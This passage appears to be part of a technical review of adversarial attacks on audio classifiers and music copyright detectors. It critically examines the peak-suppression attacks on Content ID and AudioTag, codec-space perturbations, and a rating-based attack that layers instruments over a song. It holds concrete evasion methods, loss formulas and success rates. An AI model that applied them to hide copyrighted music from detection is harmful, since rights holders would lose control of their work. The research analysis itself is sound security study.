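The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022) instead divides audio into noisy, clean and inaudible. "Clean" means the perturbation is too weak to hear, while "inaudible" covers attacks that exploit the limits of hearing, such as its frequency range. Both would count as inaudible in the table, and the survey has no category for sounds that people could hear but ignore.

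**Inaudible** is the most demanding claim, and only Vadillo and Santana's result for loud recordings comes close to supporting it. A comparison test also needs identical pairs, because people often imagine differences, as Qin's listeners did 15% of the time. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) describes a suitable design, in which 35 people judged 21 altered pairs and 9 identical ones. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026), on attacks against detectors of fake singing, gave listeners pairs labelled as original and adversarial, which may lead people to hear a difference that isn't there.

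**Audible but unnoticed.** In Qin and colleagues' tests, listeners could pick out the altered clip in a pair but did not report significantly more noise when they heard it alone. Together, these results support the claim that people can fail to notice a change they are able to hear. But even in the single-clip test, people were told to listen for noise, which someone with music on in the background would not do. *GhostPrefix* (2026) describes a more natural test, in which 20 participants believed that every clip was an ordinary recording of traffic, alarms or other everyday sounds, and rated how natural and how unusual each one seemed. In *Hearing Without Noticing?*, a 2026 study of music altered to fool voice assistants, 55.6% of 200 participants thought the altered audio was benign.

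Schönherr's transcription test is good evidence that a change can be noticed but harmless, as is the experiment in which Du and colleagues' listeners recognised altered commands almost as often as originals. Yakura and Sakuma's speech attack, in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), had to work when played through a loudspeaker. They asked 25 people per example whether they heard anything abnormal, then whether they heard any words, and finally which of eight phrases it contained. For five of the six examples, only one or two people chose the right phrase, fewer than the three expected from guessing. The paper concludes that the examples sound like mere noise and are "almost unnoticeable", but listeners can fail to understand a hidden phrase and still notice the noise that carries it.

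An uploader who attacks a copyright detector or a music recommender may only need the song to stay enjoyable, even if an audio engineer could find the perturbation. But someone who hides an alarm from a guard who also listens to the recording needs the change to go unnoticed.

SNR is the most common metric for measuring the change, and some papers also use PESQ, which estimates speech quality by simulating the human auditory system. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) uses both but states that nobody knows how closely they match human hearing. The 2022 study of quality models found that small perturbations could also fool networks trained to predict speech quality, so an attack that optimises such a network's score could raise the score without improving the sound.

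One remedy is to compare metrics with people's judgements of altered music, or to train a metric on those judgements, as Duan and colleagues did for their quantified deviation. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) compares metrics with listeners' judgements of ten-second clips from 1,000 tracks, altered with six types of perturbation. In one task, 200 volunteers rated how similar each altered clip was to its original. In another, they heard two altered versions and chose the one closer to the original. The researchers concluded that existing metrics do not match these judgements well enough and set out to train a better one.

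Metrics and listeners sometimes agree. Liu and colleagues report that the black-box version of their attack, which replaces passages of music, did better than two other black-box attacks on two audio-distance metrics and in listeners' ratings, where it averaged 3.6. This is evidence that it sounds better than those attacks, but it does not show that people would fail to notice the change.

### Perturbing a codec's code instead of the waveform

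Masking tells an attacker where to place noise in a recording. The codec attack that Bhattacharya and colleagues published in June 2026 instead perturbs a recording's code $z$ in a neural codec, the Descript Audio Codec, where it is about 320 times shorter than the waveform. The generator $G$ receives this code together with a representation $e_k$ of the label that the attacker wants:

$$\delta=\mathrm{clip}\big(G(z+e_k)+\beta z,\;-2,\,2\big),\qquad x'=\mathrm{decode}\big(\mathrm{clip}(z+\delta,\,-5,\,5)\big).$$

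The clip operation limits values to the stated range, and the generator learns the scalar $\beta$. During training, the codec and the attacked classifier stay fixed. The generator's training loss is the sum of the classifier's loss for the chosen label, a Carlini–Wagner margin over the other labels, and a penalty on the size of $\delta$. The gradient passes back through the classifier, the log-mel spectrogram and the decoder to the generator.

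The attack worked on several kinds of model. Bhattacharya and colleagues attacked two versions of CNN14, which classify city sounds and urban scenes, and a transformer that recognises 35 spoken words. They changed the transformer's answer 96.6% of the time and obtained a chosen word 77.7% of the time. An older generator that works on the waveform obtained the chosen word more often, 93.6% of the time. The team suggests that single speech sounds in a one-second clip are harder to control through the code than a continuous street scene. The attack also made ECAPA-TDNN, which checks whether two voices belong to the same speaker, accept the chosen speaker 99.8% of the time. The team leaves transfer to future work.

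They argue that small changes to the code can alter how a classifier labels a sound without adding jagged, audible noise. This is plausible, since the codec learned to produce clean audio, but the altered sounds have not been evaluated with a listening test or any quality score.

The limits on the code don't establish that the change is inaudible. The perturbation may shift any value by up to 2, when the permitted range is only −5 to 5, and the paper does not report how large the shifts usually are. A shift of a given size also has no fixed loudness, because its effect depends on how the decoder uses that value. Checking the output against a masking threshold would also be difficult, because the difference between the output and the original includes the codec's own errors as well as the effect of the perturbation.

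A listening test could separate the audible effect of the codec from that of the attack by comparing the original recording, the same recording passed through the codec without the attack, and the attacked version. If listeners could tell the original from the codec version, but not the codec version from the attacked one, the audible change would come from the codec, not the attack.

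## Gradient attacks on music copyright detectors

YouTube's copyright detector, Content ID, compares uploads with material submitted by copyright owners and lets those owners control or earn money from any copies it finds. In *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) evaded Content ID by adding perturbations, built using a substitute model, to pop songs.

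### Recognising a song by its peaks

An audio fingerprint is a compact code that a program computes from a recording to recognise it later. The substitute model follows the best-known published method, which Wang developed for the song-recognition service Shazam and described in *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm* (2003).

Wang's program computes a spectrogram and keeps only its peaks, the points with more energy than everything around them. It records when each peak occurs and at what frequency, but not how loud it is. Strong peaks tend to survive background noise, cheap microphones and compression.

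A single peak does little to identify a song, because many songs have a peak at the same frequency. So the program pairs each peak with several that follow soon after. For each pair, it stores the two frequencies and the time between the peaks as a hash. With 10 bits for each of these three numbers, there are about a billion possible hashes.

To identify a clip, the program looks up its hashes in the catalogue and notes when each one occurs in the clip and in the catalogue song. If the clip starts 60 seconds into a song, every correctly matched hash occurs 60 seconds later in the song than in the clip. Accidental matches have scattered time differences. The score is the number of hashes that share the same time difference.

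This makes the method hard to defeat. If a recording has 20 peaks per second and the program pairs each with ten others, a 15-second clip yields 3,000 hashes. Wang reports that the program can identify a heavily distorted clip of that length from 1 to 2% of its hashes, or 30 to 60 in this example. When he mixed in noise recorded in a pub, the program still recognised half of the 15-second clips at a signal-to-noise ratio of −9 dB, where the noise had almost three times the amplitude of the music.

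### Why the attacker only needs a failed match

A genre classifier has to pick one of its labels, but a copyright detector can also return no match. Saadatpanah and colleagues point out that nearly all uploads contain no protected material, and that a false match may block someone's own work. Developers therefore have to set a high threshold for reporting a match. An attacker only needs to push the song's score below that threshold and doesn't have to make the detector mistake it for another song.

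A larger catalogue requires a stricter matching threshold. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) calculate in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* that with ten million entries, a false-match rate of one in a billion per comparison would keep the risk of a false match at or below 1% per upload.

Saadatpanah and colleagues also suggest that detectors are vulnerable because many different recordings have similar features. This argument is weaker for peak-based fingerprints. Wang says his method can tell apart performances of the same song by the same artist that people can hardly distinguish.

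### Turning the peak finder into a network

Gradient attacks need a model with usable derivatives, so Saadatpanah and colleagues rewrote a simplified version of Wang's method as a small convolutional network. It needs no training, because formulas fix all its weights. The first layer smooths the waveform, and the second computes the spectrogram magnitudes $\phi(x)$. A max-pooling layer then finds the maximum in the neighbourhood of each spectrogram cell. Cells that equal this maximum are peaks, and the network marks them with a 1 in a table $\psi(x)$ that is 0 everywhere else.

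Their first loss adds up the strength of the altered recording at every peak it still shares with the original:

$$J=\sum_i \phi_i(x+r)\,\psi_i(x+r)\,\psi_i(x).$$

The binary table of peaks has no usable gradient, so the attack computes the gradient from the magnitudes. This loss works well against the network itself but transfers poorly to other detectors, because an attack can reduce it to zero by moving every peak one cell. Such a small shift might barely affect a detector with slightly different windows.

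The relaxed loss requires the area around each original peak to be clearly weaker than its wider surroundings:

$$J=\sum_i \psi_i(x)\,\max\Big(0,\;c-\big[\max_{|j|\le w_1}\phi_{i+j}(x+r)-\max_{|j|\le w_2}\phi_{i+j}(x+r)\big]\Big).$$

Here $w_1$ is the radius of the wide neighbourhood, $w_2$ that of the narrow one, and $c$ the required margin. A made-up example has seven cells in a row with strengths 4, 5, 8, 10, 8, 5 and 9, a narrow radius of 1, a wide radius of 3 and a margin of 2. The peak is the 10 in the middle. Raising the 8 to its right to 10.1 moves the peak by one cell, which satisfies the first loss. But both neighbourhoods now have a maximum of 10.1, so the relaxed loss still has its full penalty of 2. Lowering the three middle cells to 7 leaves a wide maximum of 9 and a narrow one of 7, which removes the penalty. That area no longer has a peak, and a detector with other settings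 should miss it too.

The attack replaces each maximum with a smooth approximation and limits the change to any one sample. The smoothing layer at the front of the substitute also helps the attack transfer, since it filters out jagged perturbations that would work only on that network. The layer makes the substitute harder to attack, which fits the results of Abdoli and colleagues, whose most fragile network was also their worst substitute.

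A second version, called "remix", also rewards peaks that match those of another song, so that the added sound seems more musical. It must still suppress the original peaks, because Wang's program can identify several tracks playing at once and would still recognize the original if another song were simply mixed in.

### Removing hashes from the substitute

Saadatpanah and colleagues first used the simpler loss on their own network. They rescaled the audio so that samples ranged from 0 to 1 and measured how large a perturbation it took to remove most of the hashes.

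| Hashes removed | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any sample | 0.012 | 0.023 | 0.038 |
| Average change | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

The paper labels the second row as the L2 norm, but an L2 norm can never be smaller than the largest single change. The figures make sense as root-mean-square values, and the random-noise results support this. Noise spread evenly between −0.32 and 0.32 has a root-mean-square value of 0.185, and the paper gives 0.19 for noise with that maximum.

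The team says people cannot notice these changes, but it reports no listening test. It also doesn't report whether the altered clips would have escaped a match in a catalogue. On its University of Maryland project page, *Attacks on copyright systems*, the team notes that the number of hashes needed for a match depends on how the developer balances missed songs against false alarms. If 1 to 2% of the hashes can be enough, a clip that has lost 90% of them may still be matched.

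The table's meaning also depends on whether it counts single peaks or pairs of peaks. The project page defines a hash as a pair of peaks, as Wang does, but the network in the paper outputs single peaks. A pair survives only if both its peaks do, so removing 90% of the peaks at random would leave about 1% of the pairs. If the table counts peaks, the white-box attack is much stronger than it looks.

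### The results on AudioTag and Content ID

The team then tried the relaxed attack on 30-second excerpts submitted to Content ID and to AudioTag, a free song-recognition website. They notified the affected parties before publication. The SNRs in the table are rough estimates based on an assumed average song amplitude of 0.10 to 0.15 on the same scale, which is plausible for loud pop music.

| Service | Perturbation | Largest change | Average change | Estimated SNR |
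|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioTag | Standard attack | 0.03 | 0.02 | 14 to 18 dB |
| AudioTag | Remix | 0.03 | 0.02 | 14 to 18 dB |
| AudioTag | Random noise | 0.12 | 0.06 | 4 to 8 dB |
| Content ID | Standard attack | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3 to 7 dB |
| Content ID | Remix | 0.10 | 0.08 | 2 to 5 dB |
| Content ID | Random noise | 0.32 | 0.19 | −6 to −2 dB |

Saadatpanah and colleagues reported that perturbations of these sizes fooled AudioTag on 90% of the songs and Content ID on 67%. They judged the changes for AudioTag "not easily noticeable" and those for Content ID "quite noticeable", although the songs remained immediately recognisable. Liu and colleagues later wrote that this work showed small perturbations can evade both services. That is misleading for Content ID, because the perturbation had roughly half to two-thirds of the music's amplitude on the estimate above.

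The number of songs tested is unclear. A 2019 preprint by Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein, with the same title, reports tests on only two, Stevie Wonder's "Signed, Sealed, Delivered" and Kesha's "Tik Tok". The 2020 version describes a dataset of top Billboard songs from the previous ten years but doesn't give its size. All twelve perturbation sizes are identical in the two versions, although the 2019 preprint presents them as the sizes of examples that escaped detection and the 2020 version as the sizes "required" to fool each service on 90% or 67% of the dataset. The team may have kept the old sizes and counted how many new songs those sizes worked on, but it would be surprising if the standard attack, the remix and random noise had all produced exactly the same percentage.

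A success rate for excerpts may also overstate the success rate for whole songs, because a song escapes only if the detector misses every part of it. A three-minute song contains six 30-second excerpts. If each escaped independently 67% of the time, only 9% of songs would escape completely. If some songs are easier to hide than others, the rate for whole songs would be closer to 67%.

All these results apply to AudioTag and Content ID as they were in 2019 and 2020. Their operators can change the services at any time, so the figures are weak evidence of how either would respond today.

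### Whether shared peaks explain the transfer

The attack transferred in some sense, since AudioTag and Content ID failed to recognise songs altered using a substitute model, but it needed much larger perturbations than on the substitute. An average change of 0.006 removed 99% of the substitute's hashes, while fooling AudioTag took about three times as much and Content ID about twelve times. The 2020 experiments on transfer between sound-event networks used far quieter perturbations, at around 29 dB.

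One explanation is that the commercial detectors also relied on spectral peaks. Grosche and Mueller (2012) describe these peaks as widely used in commercial products, and *PeakNetFP* (2025) also reports extensive industrial use. Because AudioTag was so easy to fool, Saadatpanah and colleagues suspected that its design resembled their substitute. On their project page, however, they write that the substitute is probably quite unlike commercial systems, which they expect are based on neural networks.

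The attack could also work on a detector that doesn't use peaks, because it weakens the most prominent parts of the spectrogram, and almost any fingerprint must depend on these to some extent. The transfer is therefore only weak evidence about how either service worked.

The comparison with random noise is meant to show that the direction of the perturbation matters. Noise needed about three times the average amplitude of the standard attack on AudioTag and 2.7 times on Content ID. But white noise is a weak control because it spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, and a detector may ignore the highest. Wang's tests, for instance, used audio with nothing above 4 kHz. In a file with 44,100 samples per second, 82% of white noise's energy lies above that limit. Filtering this part out would reduce the noise's amplitude by a factor of 2.3 without affecting a detector that ignores those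 frequencies.

Most of the attack's advantage could therefore come from putting its energy at frequencies the detector uses. A fairer control would shift the adversarial perturbation by a few seconds, keeping its loudness and mix of frequencies the same but no longer lining it up with the song's peaks. If the shifted version fooled the services less often, targeting the peaks must have contributed to the attack's success.

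Duan and colleagues later compared their own attack, which they built around human ratings, with this one.

### Newer fingerprints

Research since 2020 has moved towards neural fingerprints. A network turns each short stretch of sound into a vector, and is trained to give a recording and its distorted copies similar vectors and other recordings different ones. Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models*, trained such networks on top of large pretrained ones and used them to look up distorted ten-second clips in a catalogue of 5,000 tracks. The best network, built on the music model MuQ, ranked the right track first 88% of the time, compared with 49% for Dejavu, an open-source program similar to Shazam. On clips with altered speed, the scores were 96% and 25%.

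Dejavu's 91% score on clips whose pitch was supposed to shift by up to five semitones is hard to believe. A shift of two semitones moves a 1,000 Hz peak to 1,122 Hz, which should change the hashes. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that audfprint, another peak-based program, identified the right recording only 7% of the time after such a shift. Many of Singh and colleagues' pitch shifts may have been very small, in which case the networks' high scores on pitch would also be less impressive.

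Their test also didn't require the system to reject recordings outside the catalogue, which is what makes copyright detection difficult. Every clip came from a track in the catalogue, and the nearest track counted as the answer however poor the match. Kazempourradi and colleagues, who work for a company that develops software for tracing the origin of media files, set a threshold for each fingerprint, aiming to accept as matches 1% of queries from recordings outside the catalogue.

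| Fingerprint | Right recording ranked first | Right recording ranked first and above threshold |
|---|---|---|
| NMFP (neural, for music) | 91% | 86% |
| audfprint (peaks) | 85% | 66% |
| Chromaprint (frequency bands) | 81% | 70% |
| CLAP (neural, for the general content of a sound) | 71% | 39% |

These figures are averages over many ordinary distortions. NMFP did best, although its training data may have included some of the test music.

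A detector that resists ordinary distortion may still be vulnerable to an attack. Saadatpanah and colleagues argued that training a network on a fixed list of distortions would not protect it against a white-box attack. Araz, Cortès-Sebastià and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *Enhancing Neural Audio Fingerprint Robustness to Audio Degradation for Music Identification*, that recent neural fingerprinting systems are trained on unrealistic versions of even everyday degradation.

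Kazempourradi and colleagues attacked CLAP with repeated gradient steps. The attack hid all 60 tracks from CLAP, even at a median SNR of 43 dB, but it hardly transferred to other kinds of fingerprint. Chromaprint still matched every altered track. Audfprint missed none with the quietest perturbation and 12% with the loudest, at an SNR of around 20 dB. The 2020 attack on Content ID used a much louder perturbation, so its success doesn't contradict this result.

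Simple changes in pitch or tempo could fool the older fingerprints without gradients. For both audfprint and Chromaprint, the median pitch change that broke the match was a quarter of a semitone, the smallest the researchers tried. Changing the tempo by 2% for audfprint, or 5% for Chromaprint, had the same effect. Breaking the match for CLAP took larger changes, with a median of two semitones in pitch or 10% in tempo. Kazempourradi and colleagues call only the changes for CLAP audible, though they ran no listening test.

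They report no gradient attack on NMFP, the neural fingerprint that did best on ordinary distortions. Singh and colleagues also leave deliberate evasion to future work.

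## Adversarial music built from a model of human ratings

Saadatpanah and colleagues got pop songs past Content ID only by adding noise that they called quite noticeable. In *Perception-Aware Attack*, Duan, Qu and colleagues (2022) looked for a change that would fool the same detector but bother people less. They asked listeners to rate altered music, trained a model to predict the ratings, and used its predictions to decide what to add to a song. They added the song's own notes, played on other instruments, instead of noise.

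### What the size of a perturbation leaves out

They object to Lp norms because these measure how much the waveform changes, which may have little to do with what people hear. If an attacker adds a song to itself, for example, the perturbation is as large as the music, so the SNR is 0 dB. Noise at that level would ruin the recording, but in this case a listener hears the same song 6 dB louder.

A small change to the waveform can also distort the music more than its size suggests. Duan and colleagues examined two seconds of "Boom Boom Pow" that the earlier copyright attack had altered. The waveform had hardly changed, but the attack had suppressed one of the overtones, and the estimated pitch and rhythm differed from those of the original.

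They conclude that an Lp norm gives some information about loudness but has no clear relation to other properties that listeners notice: pitch (how high a note is), rhythm (when notes start and how long they last) and timbre (the mix of overtones that makes a violin sound different from a flute).

### Four deviations, aligned in time

To compare an altered clip with its original, the software cuts both into short frames and computes a value for each property in each frame. It then aligns the two resulting series for each property using dynamic time warping, a standard method that stretches and compresses them to find the alignment with the smallest total difference. Without this alignment, subtracting one series from the other would make a slightly late note look like a wrong note.

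For example, a made-up melody of two notes might have estimated pitches of 440, 440, 494 and 494 Hz in four frames. If the second note arrives one frame early in the altered version, the pitches become 440, 494, 494 and 494 Hz. Comparing the versions frame by frame gives an error of 54 Hz in the second frame. Time warping matches the first two frames of the original to the first frame of the altered version, and the remaining frames have the same pitch. The pitch deviation is therefore zero, as it should be, because both versions contain the same notes.

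If two clips keep perfect time with each other, a plot of their matching frames is a straight line. The software fits a line to the alignment and uses the error of the fit as the rhythm deviation. It calculates timbre deviation from MFCCs, the summary of the spectrum's shape that the Soundpark recommender also used, and loudness deviation from the logarithm of each frame's energy. It aligns these series in the same way, then reduces each set of frame differences to one number, so each pair of clips has four deviation values in total.

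Adding a song to itself doubles the amplitude and raises the log energy of every frame, so the loudness deviation also reflects the change. Whether the change counts as serious depends on what the model learns from people's ratings, not on these numbers alone.

### Sixty pairs of clips

Duan and colleagues made 60 pairs of five-second clips from eight genres. They altered some by adding white or coloured noise to less than half of the clip, at SNRs of 0, 5, 10 or 15 dB. They altered others by adding random notes from anywhere in the piano's range, played by various instruments.

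The listeners were 35 student volunteers aged 20 to 35, who all used the same earphones and could replay a clip as often as they liked. They rated how much each altered clip differed from its original.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Perfect quality, imperceptible noise |
| 1 to 2 | Good quality, quiet noise that a listener notices only after many plays |
| 2 to 3 | Noticeable, with slight noise |
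| 3 to 4 | Noticeable and noisy |
| 4 to 5 | Very noisy |

The team then tried five kinds of regression model to predict a clip's average rating from its four deviations. A random forest had by far the smallest mean squared error, 0.154, followed by support vector regression at 0.856. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.4 and 0.9 rating points. Each decision tree in the forest applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a clip, such as whether its loudness deviation is above a certain value, and predicts the average rating of the training clips that had the same results. The forest averages the trees' predictions, and Duan and colleagues call this average the quantified deviation, or qDev.

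They compared qDev with the usual measures by rank correlation, which is 1 if a measure ranks the clips in the same order as the listeners did and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.96 for qDev, 0.39 for the L2 norm, 0.09 for L-infinity and 0.01 for SNR.

To find out which properties mattered, they removed each in turn and trained the forest again.

| Property left out | Mean squared error | Increase |
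|---|---|---|
| None | 0.154 | – |
| Rhythm | 0.158 | 3% |
| Timbre | 0.189 | 23% |
| Pitch | 0.189 | 23% |
| Loudness | 0.354 | 130% |

Loudness mattered most by a wide margin, although it's the one property that Duan and colleagues say the Lp norms capture. The norms may therefore fall short partly because of how they measure loudness. The L2 norm adds up raw energy over the whole clip, while the loudness deviation takes logarithms frame by frame, which gives much more weight to a faint hiss in a quiet passage. Vadillo and Santana's results on pauses in speech commands also suggest that this difference matters.

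### The same notes on other instruments

With qDev in place of a norm, the attack becomes

$$\min_r\;\mathrm{qDev}(x,\,x+r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)\neq y,$$

where $y$ is the detector's correct answer for the song. The methods that solve this kind of problem for an Lp norm need gradients, and qDev has no useful ones. The steps that compute the deviations are not differentiable, since time warping, for example, picks one alignment out of many. The forest's output moves in jumps as well. A tiny change to a sample usually leaves every yes-or-no answer as it was, so the slope is zero almost everywhere.

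Duan and colleagues therefore restricted the search to perturbations that were likely to work. Fingerprints like Wang's depend on peaks in the spectrogram, and the peaks come largely from overtones, so a change of timbre should disturb them. To keep the music pleasant, pitch and rhythm should stay as they are. The same notes on another instrument meet both requirements. The perturbation is then a weighted mixture,

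$$r=\sum_k \theta_k\,r_k,$$

in which $r_k$ is the song's notes played on instrument $k$ and $\theta_k$ is how strongly that instrument enters the mix. Only a handful of weights remain to be chosen, so the software can try combinations of them and keep the one with the lowest qDev that still fools a substitute detector. It cuts the song into pieces where the timbre changes most and chooses the instruments afresh for each.

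Simply mixing in another song would not fool Wang's program, but the added music probably helps because its notes coincide with the original ones. Two instruments playing the same note have overtones at nearly the same frequencies but in different proportions, so the mixture can have its strongest points, or peaks, in new places. Duan and colleagues mention only the new peaks and do not measure how many of the old ones disappear.

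One example in the paper compares added instruments with added noise.

| Added sound | Pitch deviation | Rhythm deviation | Timbre deviation | Loudness deviation | qDev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | 0 | 0.85 | 25,320 | 2,873 | 2.23 |
| Noise | 0.90 | 7.24 | 19,521 | 1,988 | 3.86 |

The instruments changed the timbre and loudness more than the noise did, yet the model predicts that listeners would find them much less disturbing. Their predicted rating of 2.23 still means a noticeable change with slight noise on the listeners' scale.

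The forest seems to have relied on pitch and rhythm here, although leaving out rhythm had hardly raised its error. Both results can hold if the properties overlap, because the other three can then make up for a missing one. The prediction also extrapolates from training clips with random added notes to an attack that plays notes belonging to the song. The training data had no ratings for that kind of change, so the claim depends on the later listening tests.

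### Success rates and ratings on YouTube

Duan and colleagues took 32 hit songs from the same eight genres and confirmed that YouTube recognised the unaltered clips. They compared their attack with the earlier copyright attack, a version of that attack that also uses Qin and colleagues' masking method, and random noise. For each of the four attacks, they made 240 clips of 30 seconds that all fooled their own substitute detector, then uploaded them privately.

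Attacks that fooled the substitute did not always succeed on YouTube. All four attacks had to alter the music more to succeed more often. The table gives the average qDev at two success rates.

| Attack | qDev at 20% success | qDev at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Added instruments | 1.64 | 2.53 |
| Earlier attack with masking | 2.30 | 3.60 |
| Earlier attack | 2.70 | nearly 4 |
| Random noise | not stated | nearly 5 |

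By this measure, the instruments sounded better at 80% success than the earlier attack did at 20%. The result is weaker evidence about transfer, because the attack used some knowledge of its target. The team had roughly adjusted the substitute to match YouTube's results on some other altered clips.

The comparison also favours the new attack because it is the only one of the four that searches for a low qDev. Human ratings are a fairer measure. To collect them, the team made clips of 5 to 10 seconds and strengthened each perturbation until the clip just escaped YouTube's detector. The listeners were 14 people from the first study and 15 new students. Both groups rated the instrument perturbations better than those from every other attack in all eight genres. The paper gives the exact averages for classical music.

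| Attack, classical music | Returning listeners | New listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Added instruments | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| Earlier attack with masking | 2.59 | 2.56 |
| Earlier attack | 3.15 | 2.91 |
| Random noise | 3.40 | 3.12 |

This is good evidence that people prefer the added instruments, and it doesn't depend on qDev being accurate. However, the advantage over the earlier attack is 2.44 points for the returning listeners but only 1.30 for the new ones. Classical music was also one of the easiest genres to alter. For rock, the added instruments scored 2.04 and 2.60, both in the "noticeable" range.

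The choice of instruments and their weights also mattered. In a separate test, the team added one randomly chosen instrument at a random strength and grouped the clips by qDev. At a qDev of 2.5, 31% of the clips escaped detection, compared with about 80% for the full search. At the same qDev, randomly altering the pitch of the added notes succeeded 20% of the time and altering their tempo 16%, which supports the decision to focus on timbre. At a qDev of 1.5, the rates were 14% for the random instrument, 9% for pitch and 8% for tempo, but with 64 clips per method, the random instrument's lead was only three or four clips, too few to be meaningful.

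Duan and colleagues played listeners 16 altered 30-second clips without the originals, as people would hear them in daily life. Listeners who knew a song rated it from memory, averaging 1.62 in the returning group and 2.12 in the new one. Listeners who didn't know it said whether anything seemed abnormal. The team reports that 81% of the returning group and 70% of the new group did not clearly notice anything, which seems to include people who answered "not sure". Nobody found anything wrong with the R&B clips, but at least 30% of the answers for rock were "abnormal".

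These figures are hard to interpret because the test included no unaltered clips. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, 19% of answers reported noise in untouched recordings. If people are about as suspicious of untouched music, the returning group barely noticed the added instruments, while some of the new group's suspicion came from the attack. Duan and colleagues think that casual listeners would notice even less, since the participants were listening for faults. That is reasonable, but casual listeners would also report fewer faults in unaltered clips.

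Duan and colleagues reported their findings to Google, which first classified the issue as an abuse risk and then decided not to track it as a security bug. Google pointed out that it removes copyrighted material when the owner asks. The success rates apply to YouTube's detector as it was in 2022.

### Whether qDev predicts ratings of new clips

The rank correlation of 0.96, unusually high for a model of hearing, probably comes from clips that the model had learned from. The paper describes no split of the 60 pairs into training and test sets. It reports that the error of 0.154 arose "during testing" but later calls it the training error.

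The distinction is especially important for a random forest. In the usual version, each tree trains on a random draw that contains about 63% of the clips, so most of the trees that rate a training clip were trained on its rating. Suppose each tree exactly reproduces the ratings it was trained on. A forest with a mean squared error of 1.14 on unfamiliar clips, little better than linear regression, would then appear to have an error of about 0.154 when tested on its training clips.

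The real forest did better than that. The later YouTube tests used new clips, and Duan and colleagues report all five models' errors on them.

| Model | Error in the first study | New clips, returning listeners | New clips, new listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.154 | 0.411 | 0.585 |
| Support vector regression | 0.856 | 2.289 | 2.617 |
| Linear regression | 1.235 | 1.583 | 1.957 |
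| Bayesian ridge | 1.263 | 1.501 | 1.852 |
| Logistic regression | 1.657 | 1.926 | 2.210 |

The forest's error rose to between 2.7 and 3.8 times its original value, but it remained clearly the best model. Its typical error for new listeners was about 0.8 rating points. This is accurate enough to distinguish added instruments from loud noise but, as Duan and colleagues acknowledge, not to choose between two mixtures with predicted ratings of 2.0 and 2.1.

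They give no rank correlation for the new clips, but the test without originals allows a rough estimate. If we rank the eight genres by average qDev and by average rating, the correlation is 0.93 for the returning listeners and 0.52 for the new ones. With only eight genres, the second figure could easily be due to chance. The largest error was for country music, for which the model predicted 1.69 and the new listeners gave 2.66.

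On average, the model did not rate the clips too favourably, although an attack that searches for the lowest prediction might be expected to find clips where it does. The mean qDev in that test was 2.07, close to the new listeners' 2.12 and above the returning listeners' 1.62.

### Loud noises and quiet perturbations

The first study's low correlations for SNR and the norms don't show that these measures are nearly useless for the quiet perturbations in much of the research on classifiers, though later papers have treated them that way. Its noises had SNRs of 0 to 15 dB, so relative to the music even the quietest had about 18 times the amplitude of the 40 dB perturbations in the instrument experiments of Prinz and colleagues. When everyone can hear the sounds, their character may well matter more than their energy. But any perturbation becomes inaudible if it is quiet enough, so SNR must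 matter at some point.

The forest can't be used at 40 dB either. Each of its predictions is an average of training ratings, so it can't predict a smaller deviation than listeners gave the mildest clip in the study. Its predictions for perturbations at 40 and 60 dB would both be roughly the same as that clip's rating.

Mixing noises with notes also lowers the correlations. A soft, steady hiss may annoy people more than a pleasant extra note with ten times its energy, so a measure of energy will rank the combined set badly even if it ranks the noises well. Duan, Qu and colleagues (2023) provide evidence for this from speech in *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples*. They asked 30 students to rate 90 altered recordings on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is closest to the original, and trained a new forest on speech in the same way as for qDev. The table gives the rank correlations with the ratings.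 The norms should correlate negatively, because a larger perturbation should get a lower rating.

| Change to the speech | Forest | L2 | L-infinity | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 0.79 | −0.93 | −0.92 | 0.40 |
| Added everyday sounds | 0.96 | −0.28 | −0.48 | 0.42 |
| Changed pitch or speed | 0.91 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| All three together | 0.92 | −0.37 | −0.46 | 0.13 |

For noise alone, both norms ranked the clips better than the forest did. The forest's figures are probably too high, since it seems to have learned from the same ratings. The value of 0.40 for SNR is odd next to −0.93 for L2, because the two should be similar in size and opposite in sign unless the recordings differed greatly in volume. Even so, the 2022 claim is too broad, because norms can work well for comparing noises with one another, though they are poor at comparing different kinds of change. Most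 of the attacks on classifiers described so far add something like noise.

*Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* uses 200 volunteers' judgments of 18,000 pairs of clips, including some with quieter noise, at SNRs of up to 40 dB. On held-out clips, the rank correlation with listeners' choices was 0.26 for SNR, 0.44 for the best existing metric and 0.65 for a new model trained to evaluate similarity. These figures again combine noise with other changes, such as shifts in pitch or speed. SNR is meaningless for a change of speed, because the original and altered waveforms soon stop lining up and their difference becomes as large as the music. The study did not test qDev, and its 0.65 cannot be compared with qDev's 0.96, which was probably measured on training clips.

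### Whose ratings the model learned

Duan and colleagues say their results describe young adults without musical expertise. A sound engineer might notice an extra clarinet at once. Many older people hear high frequencies poorly and might miss a hiss that bothered the students. Liu and colleagues also caution that the attack could generalise less well because it relies on subjective ratings.

In the test without originals, the new students' average rating was half a point higher than the returning students', and the gap was 0.9 points for classical music when the original was available. The returning students had practised with the scale, and the model had learned partly from their ratings. Groups with the same background can evidently give different ratings, so the exact boundary between "good" and "noticeable" is not very reliable. The ranking of the attacks is more reliable because both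 groups agreed on it.

Average ratings also obscure how the most perceptive listeners respond. In the first study, the ratings for every pair varied and included outliers. Minimising the average makes sense for an uploader who wants most of an audience to enjoy a song. But an attacker who must get past one attentive listener needs to know how the most perceptive listeners would rate the clip, which qDev does not estimate.

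### One score for transfer and perception

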